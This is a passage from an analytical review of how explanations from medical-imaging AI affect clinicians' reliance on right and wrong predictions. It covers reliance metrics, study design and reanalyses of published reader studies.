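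Accuracy alone can hide opposite kinds of behaviour, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, illustrate with a hypothetical experiment. The software is right in 70% of cases, and people without an explanation follow half of its predictions at random. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of predictions, another makes them follow 90%, and both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The formula gives the remaining figures:

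| | a_R | a_W | Discrimination | Accuracy at p = 0.7 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| first explanation | 43% | 0% | 43 points | 60% | 71% | 49% |
| second explanation | 86% | 100% | −14 points | 60% | 43% | 77% |

The first explanation helps people reject every wrong prediction, but they also reject many right ones. The second makes them follow nearly every prediction, including all the wrong ones. If the software is right 90% of the time, the second explanation leads to much better decisions despite its negative discrimination, because following nearly every prediction works well when the software is usually right. Researchers should therefore report how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

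The rates measure how often clinicians answer correctly, not whether their reasons are good. If a clinician sets aside the AI's prediction for patient C because it is based on the drain, and then misses the faint fluid, her decision is justified but her a_R falls. Over many cases, good reasons should still lead to higher discrimination than poor ones.

High discrimination can also come from the clinician's own skill, without any reliance on the software. Suppose a radiologist never looks at the software and diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, whether the software is right or wrong about them. The radiologist will match 80% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones, which is a discrimination of 60 points.

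### Changes of mind

Researchers can isolate the software's influence by asking clinicians for a diagnosis before and after showing them the prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour, and 20 of them used such a two-step design.

The first answer, the prediction and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the four in which the first answer and the prediction agree, because someone who already agreed with the software may not have relied on it. They calculate two ratios from the other four:

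relative AI reliance = switches to a right prediction / cases with a wrong first answer and a right prediction

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and a wrong prediction

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays and the software is right about 80 of them. Her first answer is wrong for 15 of those 80, and she switches to the software's answer in 6 of the 15, so her relative AI reliance is 0.40. Of the 20 X-rays that the software gets wrong, she is right about 12 at first and keeps her answer for 9, so her relative self-reliance is 0.75. If she never changes an answer that the software agrees with, she ends up agreeing with 71 of the 80 correct predictions, so her a_R is 89%, but she had already given 65 of those 71 answers before seeing the prediction. Overall, she corrects 6 answers and gives up 3 that were right, which raises her accuracy from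 77% to 80%. Her discrimination falls from 41 to 34 points, because her agreement with wrong predictions rises more than her agreement with correct ones.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw only the AI's prediction, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most. Seeing these words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly.

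This conclusion is too strong, because a real fall can be too small for a study to detect. It is better to test whether the explanation's effect differs between right and wrong predictions, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. In that study, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether participants followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, the higher score should not be read as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

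The two ratios often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. Publishing only one ratio can therefore make any explanation look good or bad, depending on which one is reported. In the dermatology experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), professionals had a high average relative self-reliance of 0.85, but their relative AI reliance was 0.10, so they rarely switched to the software's answer when it was right and they were wrong.

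Both ratios depend on a small part of the data. The radiologist above read 100 X-rays, but her ratios come from 15 and 12 of them. If her first answers had never differed from the software's, both ratios would be 0/0. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that the two-step procedure may lead people to cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions do not begin with an independent one. If a hospital plans to show the prediction together with the scan, the main study should do the same and measure a_R and a_W. Researchers can then run a smaller two-step study to investigate why those rates changed.

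### What trust ratings leave out

Trust is an attitude to the software as a whole, so a single trust rating cannot show whether someone treats its right and wrong predictions differently. In the hotel review experiment, relative AI reliance rose by 9 points with explanations, but average trust was almost the same (4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them), so measuring trust alone would have missed the change.

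Ratings do not predict behaviour well even when the two are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The rest may come from influences such as time pressure, which can make someone follow software they distrust.

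Confidence is also a weak measure of whether reliance is justified. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding an explanation made them only more confident. Ratings are still worth collecting, because clinicians may refuse to use software they dislike, but they don't show whether clinicians are right to rely on it.

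### Groups to compare

An experiment on counterfactual images needs at least four conditions:

| What clinicians see | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| the scan only | how well they diagnose without help |
| the scan and the prediction | the effect of the prediction |
| the same, with another explanation, such as a saliency map | the effect of having any explanation |
| the same, with a counterfactual image | what the counterfactual adds |

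Researchers need the second condition to avoid crediting the counterfactual with an improvement that came from the prediction, and the third to tell whether a simpler explanation would have done as well. A fifth condition could use fake counterfactuals, like those suggested earlier for the prediction test. If clinicians do just as well with the fakes, any benefit from the real counterfactuals did not come from anything specific to the classifier.

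The model's accuracy on the same cases is easy to calculate and can change the conclusion about whether reliance was justified. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the scan with earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3, although the last improvement was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

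### The mix of cases

If diagnostic software is right 90% of the time, a clinician who reads 60 scans will see about six wrong predictions, too few to estimate a_W. Researchers therefore raise the proportion of errors. The model in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them.

Adding errors is reasonable if researchers measure a_R and a_W separately and then use the software's real accuracy in the formula. Otherwise, accuracy on the study's cases can make the worse explanation look better. In the table of hypothetical explanations above, the first scores nearly 30 points higher than the second when half the predictions are wrong, but lower by the same margin when one in ten is wrong.

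The calculation assumes that people would follow right and wrong predictions at the same rates if the software were more accurate, which may not be true. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly capable software and too little on weaker software. Clinicians who notice that half the predictions in a study are wrong may start to doubt all of them. A careful study would include a group that sees a realistic share of errors, to check whether the rates stay the same. That group would need more readers or more scans, because each reader would see few errors.

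Counterfactuals can expose shortcut errors like patient D's but not errors like patient B's, so a study that included only shortcut errors would exaggerate the benefit. Researchers should draw the errors at random from those the classifier makes in practice. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated software, whose errors may not resemble real ones. Researchers should also include a realistic share of patients with the disease, or report results separately for diseased and healthy patients.

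### Order, readers and time

If every clinician sees the predictions first without explanations and then with them, some of the improvement may come from practice. Nicolson and colleagues used a fixed order of this kind. The usual remedy is to have half the clinicians start with explanations and the other half without them. Clinicians should not judge the same scan twice within a short time, because they may remember it. Researchers can prepare two equally difficult sets of scans and swap them between clinicians, so that each set appears equally often in each condition.

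Many decisions from a few clinicians provide less evidence than the same number of independent decisions, because each person's decisions are correlated. The standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between them. Suppose ten radiologists each see 20 wrong predictions and r is 0.1. Their 200 decisions are equivalent to 200/2.9, or about 69 independent ones. If a_W is 50%, the margin of error is about ±12 points, compared with ±7 for 200 independent decisions. If 40 radiologists each see 5 wrong predictions, the 200 decisions are equivalent to 143 independent ones, and the margin is ±8 points. Recruiting more radiologists is therefore better than giving each of them more scans. The study also needs many different scans, since a result based on 20 wrong predictions may depend on those particular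 ones.

Averages over a few clinicians can also hide large differences between them. In the ultrasound study, clinicians agreed with the model on 70% of images before they saw explanations and 73% afterwards, but one clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98% and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Researchers should publish each clinician's rates. They should also study clinicians rather than laypeople, whom 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used.

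Studies should report time per case because hospitals pay for clinicians' time and because longer inspection could improve decisions by itself. If clinicians with counterfactuals take longer, a comparison group should spend the same time looking at the scan and the prediction without counterfactuals.

### Stroke patients raising a cup

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) measured how counterfactuals affected clinicians' reliance as well as their opinions. Seven therapists, averaging about 13 years' experience, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. The participants scored how far the patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning. A neural network predicted the same scores from the positions of the patient's joints.

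The counterfactuals were sentences about measured features of the movement, not altered images. According to one, the network's score for range of motion would drop from 2 to 0 if a shoulder measurement and an elbow measurement fell to certain values. In the comparison condition, participants saw a chart of the three features that had most influenced the prediction. In the counterfactual condition, they also saw the sentences. Everyone made eight assessments in each condition, in random order, and answered both before and after seeing the software's output. The software was wrong in five of the eight cases.

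With counterfactuals, participants made 29 fewer wrong decisions out of 136, or 21%, but took an average of 75 seconds per assessment instead of 57. Their trust in the software was 45.20 out of 100, compared with 73.78 when they saw only the chart. They also found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, but were evenly split on which version they preferred.

In both conditions, people mostly did worse with the software than alone, except for a marginal improvement among therapists. A decline is unsurprising when most of the advice is wrong. The counterfactuals therefore mainly limited how much the software worsened performance.

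Lee and Chew suggest that the lower trust was better calibrated, because 45.20 is closer to the software's 37.5% accuracy in the study. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and the 37.5% resulted from how they chose the cases. On the full set of videos, the network's F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and is at most 1) was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. The lower trust could well be too low for software with those scores.

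### Doubt or discrimination

The 21% figure combines two opposite changes. Participants followed wrong advice less often, by 39 decisions, but they also followed right advice less often, by 10. Lee and Chew give both counts as shares of all decisions. Dividing them instead by the number of wrong or right predictions that each group saw gives the changes in a_W and a_R. None of the percentages in this table appear in the paper:

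| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| wrong advice followed less often | 11 of 35 decisions (31 points) | 28 of 50 decisions (56 points) |
| right advice followed less often | 6 of 21 decisions (29 points) | 4 of 30 decisions (13 points) |
| gain in discrimination | 3 points | 43 points |
| software accuracy above which the benefit vanishes | 52% | 81% |
| extra errors per 100 decisions if the software is 90% accurate | 23 | 6 |

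The therapists became almost equally reluctant to follow right and wrong advice, which improved their decisions because most of the advice in the study was wrong. The laypeople also became more sceptical, but mainly towards wrong advice. If the counts reflect the effect of the explanations, the laypeople became better at telling right advice from wrong.

The last two rows come from the accuracy formula. Adding counterfactuals changes accuracy by

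(1 − p) × (fall in a_W) − p × (fall in a_R)

For the therapists, this is zero when p = 0.314/(0.314 + 0.286) = 0.52. At p = 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.314 − 0.9 × 0.286 = −0.23, or 23 more errors per 100 decisions. The explanation that helped in the study would therefore do considerable harm with software good enough for a hospital to buy.

The therapists' doubt may come from the form of the explanation. A counterfactual describes what would have to change for the software to give the opposite answer, so it could work as an argument for that answer whether or not the original prediction is right. The extra reading time could also have made people more critical. Lee and Chew's design cannot separate these possibilities, because the comparison condition had no additional text.

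The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about either group. Each therapist saw only three correct predictions per condition, so two therapists could account for the entire fall of six. The formula also assumes two possible answers, but the scores had three levels, so someone who rejected a wrong score of 2 could still have chosen a wrong score of 1. The published counts are consistent only if rejecting wrong advice led to a correct decision as often as the formula assumes.

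The participants' first answers raise a more serious doubt. When the software was wrong, seeing its output lowered laypeople's F1 score by 18.0 points (out of 100) with the chart alone and by 14.0 points with counterfactuals. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. The differences between conditions, 4 points for laypeople and 6 for therapists, are far smaller than the 56 and 31 points in the table. F1 scores and shares of decisions are not directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the groups' answers may already have differed between conditions before anyone saw an explanation, perhaps because one set of videos was harder. Calculating relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from the first answers would help to show whether they did.

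The figures for 90% accuracy also assume that people would doubt accurate software as much as they doubted this software. Participants had reason to become suspicious because five of the eight predictions they saw were wrong. Therapists using a better system might reject fewer of its correct predictions. A follow-up study could test this by giving one group of therapists the original mix and another group a mix with seven correct predictions in eight. If the second group still followed correct advice much less often with counterfactuals than without them, this would show that counterfactuals do harm even when the software is usually right.

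## What studies of clinicians have found

The therapists in Lee and Chew's study read sentences about a patient's movements, so their sceptical response to counterfactuals may not carry over to altered images. The most direct test with images appears to be *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, in which two radiologists judged 240 positive predictions, half of them false. Counterfactuals raised their confidence slightly, but the results don't establish that the radiologists became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

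### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

The classifier predicted six findings: an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, lung opacity, a mass, and atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung). For each finding, the researchers chose 20 true positives and 20 false positives. Two radiologists, one with 2 years' experience and the other with 12, saw every X-ray twice, once with three saliency maps and once with a Latent Shift animation and a heat map of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the model's prediction from 1 to 5. An ideal explanation would lead to a 5 for every true positive and a 1 for every false positive.

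With counterfactuals, the average rating rose by 0.15 for true positives (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 for false positives (p = 0.57). One significant result beside a non-significant one does not show that the two differ. The number that matters is the gap between them, 0.11, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. Each average rests on 240 changes in rating, with standard deviations of 0.95 for true positives and 1.06 for false positives. If the ratings were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

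√(0.95²/240 + 1.06²/240) ≈ 0.09

The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.29. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because two people gave all the ratings. Even with independent ratings, a study would need more than five times as many to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.11.

The improvement also came from only two of the six findings. For masses, radiologists' confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. Every finding had the same number of X-rays, so the average change for the other four can be calculated from the overall averages. For those four (effusion, pneumothorax, enlarged heart and lung opacity), the counterfactuals raised confidence by an average of about 0.1 for both true and false positives.

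The result for masses could be due to chance. With 40 ratings in each group, the standard error of the 0.40 gap is about 0.22. If counterfactuals had no effect on any finding, the best of the six findings would still show a gap at least this large about one time in five. But the paper also describes how the explanation helped. The classifier sometimes classified a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, as a mass. In the animation the port shrank, which made it clear that the classifier was responding to the port rather than a mass. Removing the drain was supposed to help with patient D in the same way. A sharp saliency map could also have highlighted the port, but a reader might have thought the highlight marked a mass hidden behind it.

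One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier was using the chest tube to detect pneumothorax. A good explanation should raise this kind of suspicion, but the paper reports no test of whether the radiologist was right.

The radiologists did not record diagnoses, so the study cannot show whether the changes in their confidence would have changed a decision. They also saw no predictions without an explanation. If saliency maps make readers worse at spotting errors, counterfactual explanations could have a small advantage over them and still be no better than no explanation. All 240 predictions were positive, so the study did not test cases where the classifier missed disease.

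Errors in the labels may have hidden a real benefit. The X-rays come from a public collection labeled by software that extracted diagnoses from radiology reports. Some of the "false positives" may therefore show a finding that the report left out, and a radiologist who believed such a prediction would have been right.

### Counterfactual studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not filled these gaps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging software. They found 51, of which five used counterfactuals. These include the GANterfactual experiment and MiMICRI. Two others, both from 2025, are InstructX2X, which edits one region of a medical image, and a framework for detecting dementia. The review lists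 neither of the 2025 studies as having tested whether clinicians accept wrong predictions.

The fifth study, by Cabitza and colleagues, did include such a test. According to the review, the study's explanations gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, which is different from showing how a scan would have to change for the AI's diagnosis to change.

A limited search found no newer reader studies that recorded what clinicians decided when they saw counterfactual images alongside wrong predictions. Kelly and colleagues (September 2026) leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find their images useful for auditing. The best available evidence on how clinicians respond to right and wrong predictions shown with altered medical images is therefore still two radiologists' confidence ratings. Ud Din and colleagues' review omits both the study that collected those ratings and Singla and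 colleagues' study of radiology residents.

### What the 2026 review shows about safety

Most studies in the review measured whether clinicians understood, trusted or liked an explanation. Far fewer tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically, which the review calls safety.

| What the studies measured | Studies with an explicit test | Positive results |
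|---|---|---|
| understanding | 33 | 25 |
| trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 |
| safety | 6 | 2 |

Of the other four safety tests, two were negative, one found no effect and one was mixed. The 23 positive results for decisions are weaker evidence than they appear, because clinicians can become more accurate simply by following a good classifier more often. Several of the studies with mixed results found that explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

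The evidence is also thin. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Even the safety results need careful interpretation. For one study with a negative result, the review gives a compliance rate of 86%, but describes it in one place as compliance with deliberately wrong predictions and in another as compliance with predictions in general. That rate would be alarming if the predictions were deliberately wrong, but could be reasonable if it covered predictions in general and the software was usually right.

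Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless conclude that example-based explanations, which include counterfactuals and similar past cases, had the most consistently positive results. They name the GANterfactual experiment as the strongest evidence. The review acknowledges that most of the experiment's 118 participants had no medical training, yet it includes all of them in its total of 861 clinicians, almost one in seven. The review also says that counterfactuals did significantly better than both kinds of heat map on every measure, including trust, but the difference in trust between counterfactuals and LIME was not significant. Since participants mainly predicted the classifier's answers, the experiment can't show that clinicians make better decisions with counterfactuals.

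The safety record of example-based explanations depends on how one classifies a single study. The review lists prototypes, which are typical examples from the training data, as example-based explanations. But its discussion of safety groups a mixed result for prototypes with the failures of heat maps and other attribution methods. If that study counts as example-based, the category has two positive safety results and one mixed one.

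### Evidence on both sides, and similar cases

Both positive safety results come from Cabitza and colleagues. Their 2025 study, with ten clinicians, replaced the usual single prediction with what they call a judicial protocol, in which the software presents evidence for and against a diagnosis and the clinician decides. According to the review, diagnostic accuracy improved, and the clinicians' trust matched the software's reliability better than when they saw one prediction.

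In the 2024 study, 16 clinicians saw similar earlier cases instead of a heat map. Cabitza and colleagues call the design "frictional" because it deliberately leaves clinicians some work to do. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. The review reports that the design did not make clinicians complacent, but it does not give separate figures for right and wrong predictions.

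The judicial protocol might help with the four effusion patients. For patient D, the software might list the drain as evidence for an effusion and the mostly dark lung base as evidence against it. A clinician would recognise the drain as weak evidence, because it shows only that somebody once treated an effusion. A counterfactual image with the drain removed would prompt the same thought.

Similar cases could help with patient B, but a counterfactual cannot, because it does not use the confirmed diagnoses of other patients. Suppose the software finds the five most similar X-rays in the hospital's archive, and three turned out to show fluid and two pneumonia. The clinician would then know that this kind of shadow often has another cause.

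The two kinds of explanation therefore reveal different errors. Similar cases may not reveal a shortcut, particularly if the software ranks similarity by how the lungs look and not by whether there is a drain. If it ranks similarity by the classifier's internal features instead, all five X-rays might show a drain, and an attentive reader could notice this.

A counterfactual image also supports the alternative diagnosis less than the judicial protocol does. The protocol offers reasons to think that this patient might not have an effusion. The counterfactual shows an imaginary X-ray on which the classifier would report none. Because the patient's real X-ray looks so different, a clinician may reasonably conclude that the fluid is there.

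For these reasons, the two successes are not good evidence for counterfactual images. They do suggest a display worth testing, one that shows several counterfactuals at once, such as an image with the drain deleted and another with the lung base cleared, and prints the probability for each. The clinician could then weigh competing explanations of the same prediction. But both studies were small, and neither tested that display.

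### Heat maps, text and prototypes

Studies of other kinds of explanation show what counterfactuals would have to improve on. In the most informative, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with software that was right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays, participants saw only the software's suggestion. For the rest, they also saw a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they sounded like a radiologist's reasoning even when the suggestion was wrong.

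When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text did not reduce accuracy overall, because participants also accepted more correct suggestions. But they rated it much more highly than its performance justified. On average, they ranked the software with text first and the software with saliency maps last, and estimated that the saliency-map software was 17% less accurate, although both used the same classifier.

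Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Explanations helped when good ones came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions. In these cases, participants who saw both text and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

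The four effusion patients fit this scheme closely, provided the software shows the drain disappearing for patients C and D. Patient A has a correct prediction with a sensible explanation, and patient D has a wrong prediction with a suspicious one, so both explanations would guide the clinician correctly. The explanations for patients B and C would mislead, because B's makes a wrong prediction look sensible and C's makes a correct one look suspicious. In the earlier example of 100 positive predictions, the explanation would guide the clinician correctly in 78 cases and mislead in 22. It is unknown whether clinicians would respond to counterfactuals as Kayser and colleagues' participants did to text and heat maps.

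*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for prototypes in a small study. Six radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans with a model that predicts how likely a nodule is to be malignant. The model can also score visible features, such as how round the nodule is, and show a prototype, or typical training image, for each score. With these explanations, the radiologists were more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong. They also said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which is probably why they found them so persuasive.

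Gallée and colleagues therefore recommend using the explanations mainly during development and testing. In the clinic, the software would only warn radiologists about malignant nodules they might have missed. Radiologists would then see fewer explanations that could mislead them, but an explanation could still persuade them to accept a false warning.

Prototypes did less to persuade the ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated fetal age in Nicolson and colleagues' study. Their confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, but their trust in the model did not change significantly. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference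 that could easily be chance. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, while those who found them unhelpful tended to get worse. But nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit.

Heat maps have mostly had little effect on decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the software's prediction and to 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the second increase was not significant. Ud Din and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment with 92 radiologists reading mammograms, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers in that experiment drew the heat maps by hand, so a fault in a particular heat-map method can't explain the result.

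Over-reliance also appears in newer research. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% said it was important for software to explain a diagnosis, and half trusted false diagnoses that came with an explanation. This doesn't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust, since that would require comparing them with false diagnoses that had no explanation. The physicians gave their highest rating to a written report with a box around the abnormality. Kayser and colleagues' participants also preferred text.

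Two studies outside imaging used explanations that were wholly or partly counterfactual. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues in which 41 physicians and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions and saw four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. The participants found counterfactuals and examples easier to understand than the other kinds. But explanations made them more inclined to accept the software's recommendations and did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

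In the other study, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), 28 health workers, mostly nurses, estimated patients' risk of a heart attack before and after seeing the software's suggestion. The explanation marked conditions in the patient's history that had influenced the software, and conditions absent from it that would have changed the suggestion. With the explanation, participants moved further towards the software's answer, typically by about 31% of the distance from their first estimate. However, every suggestion was correct, so more reliance could only look like an improvement.

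### Comparison or persuasion

Ud Din and colleagues think that example-based explanations work because they make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a heat map lets them look passively at a highlighted area. Comparing takes deliberate thought, and deliberate thought should expose errors. A less hopeful account is that explanations mainly shift people's general willingness to follow the software. A persuasive explanation raises it, and a laborious or confusing one lowers it. These accounts predict different behaviour:

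| What the explanation does | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|
| prompts analysis | as often or more often | less often |
| persuades | more often | more often |
| creates doubt | less often | less often |

Much of the evidence is consistent with explanations changing how much clinicians rely on a model regardless of whether it is right. The radiologists in Gallée and colleagues' study followed the model more closely whether it was right or wrong. In the two-radiologist study, confidence in true and false positives rose by the same amount for four of the six findings. Lee and Chew's therapists instead became more reluctant to follow both right and wrong advice. The main support for the idea that comparison prompts analysis comes from Cabitza and colleagues' two studies, which had 26 participants in total.

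Showing clinicians alternatives is also not enough by itself. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report, describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues of radiologists who used a large language model. Radiologists were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain a finding. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance. This suggests that comparing alternatives is not what helps, but the result may not apply to Cabitza and colleagues' protocol, which gives reasons for and against the alternatives instead of only naming them.

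Effort alone does not explain the results either. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent about 43 seconds on each X-ray with either text alone or text and a saliency map, compared with 36 seconds with no explanation. Yet they accepted more wrong suggestions with text alone than with both, so what they looked at during the extra time seems to have mattered more than the amount of time.

This suggests a more modest account than either of the others. Clinicians use what an explanation contains, but they judge whether it makes medical sense, which is only loosely related to whether the prediction is right. If the software reports a mass and the counterfactual shrinks a port, the explanation makes no medical sense, so the radiologist doubts the prediction. If the software reports an effusion and the counterfactual clears the lung base, the explanation makes sense, so the radiologist believes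 the prediction, even for patient B. This account predicts that counterfactuals should improve decisions about errors that come from shortcuts, have no effect on other errors or make them harder to spot, and lead clinicians to reject some correct predictions, like patient C's. It fits the pattern in Kayser and colleagues' results better than a uniform shift in trust does, and it could explain why the radiologists' confidence improved for masses but not for most other findings.

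Fake counterfactuals of the kind suggested earlier could help distinguish between the accounts, because they require as much comparison as real ones but contain no information about the classifier. If comparison itself prompts analysis, both fake and real counterfactuals should help clinicians catch more errors of every kind. If the information about the classifier matters, only real counterfactuals should help, and only with shortcut errors. If neither is true, counterfactuals will change how often clinicians follow predictions by the same amount whether the predictions are right or wrong.

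Clinicians also have to make the comparison to benefit from it. In an earlier study by Naiseh and colleagues, also summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, physicians and pharmacists often skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. Naiseh and colleagues proposed requiring users to engage with the explanation or confirm their decision before it takes effect. For a counterfactual image, the software could ask the radiologist to name what changed before accepting the prediction. The answer would show whether the radiologist had noticed the drain, but this step would add time to every case, and several participants in the chemotherapy experiment were already reluctant to use the tool because it took mental effort.
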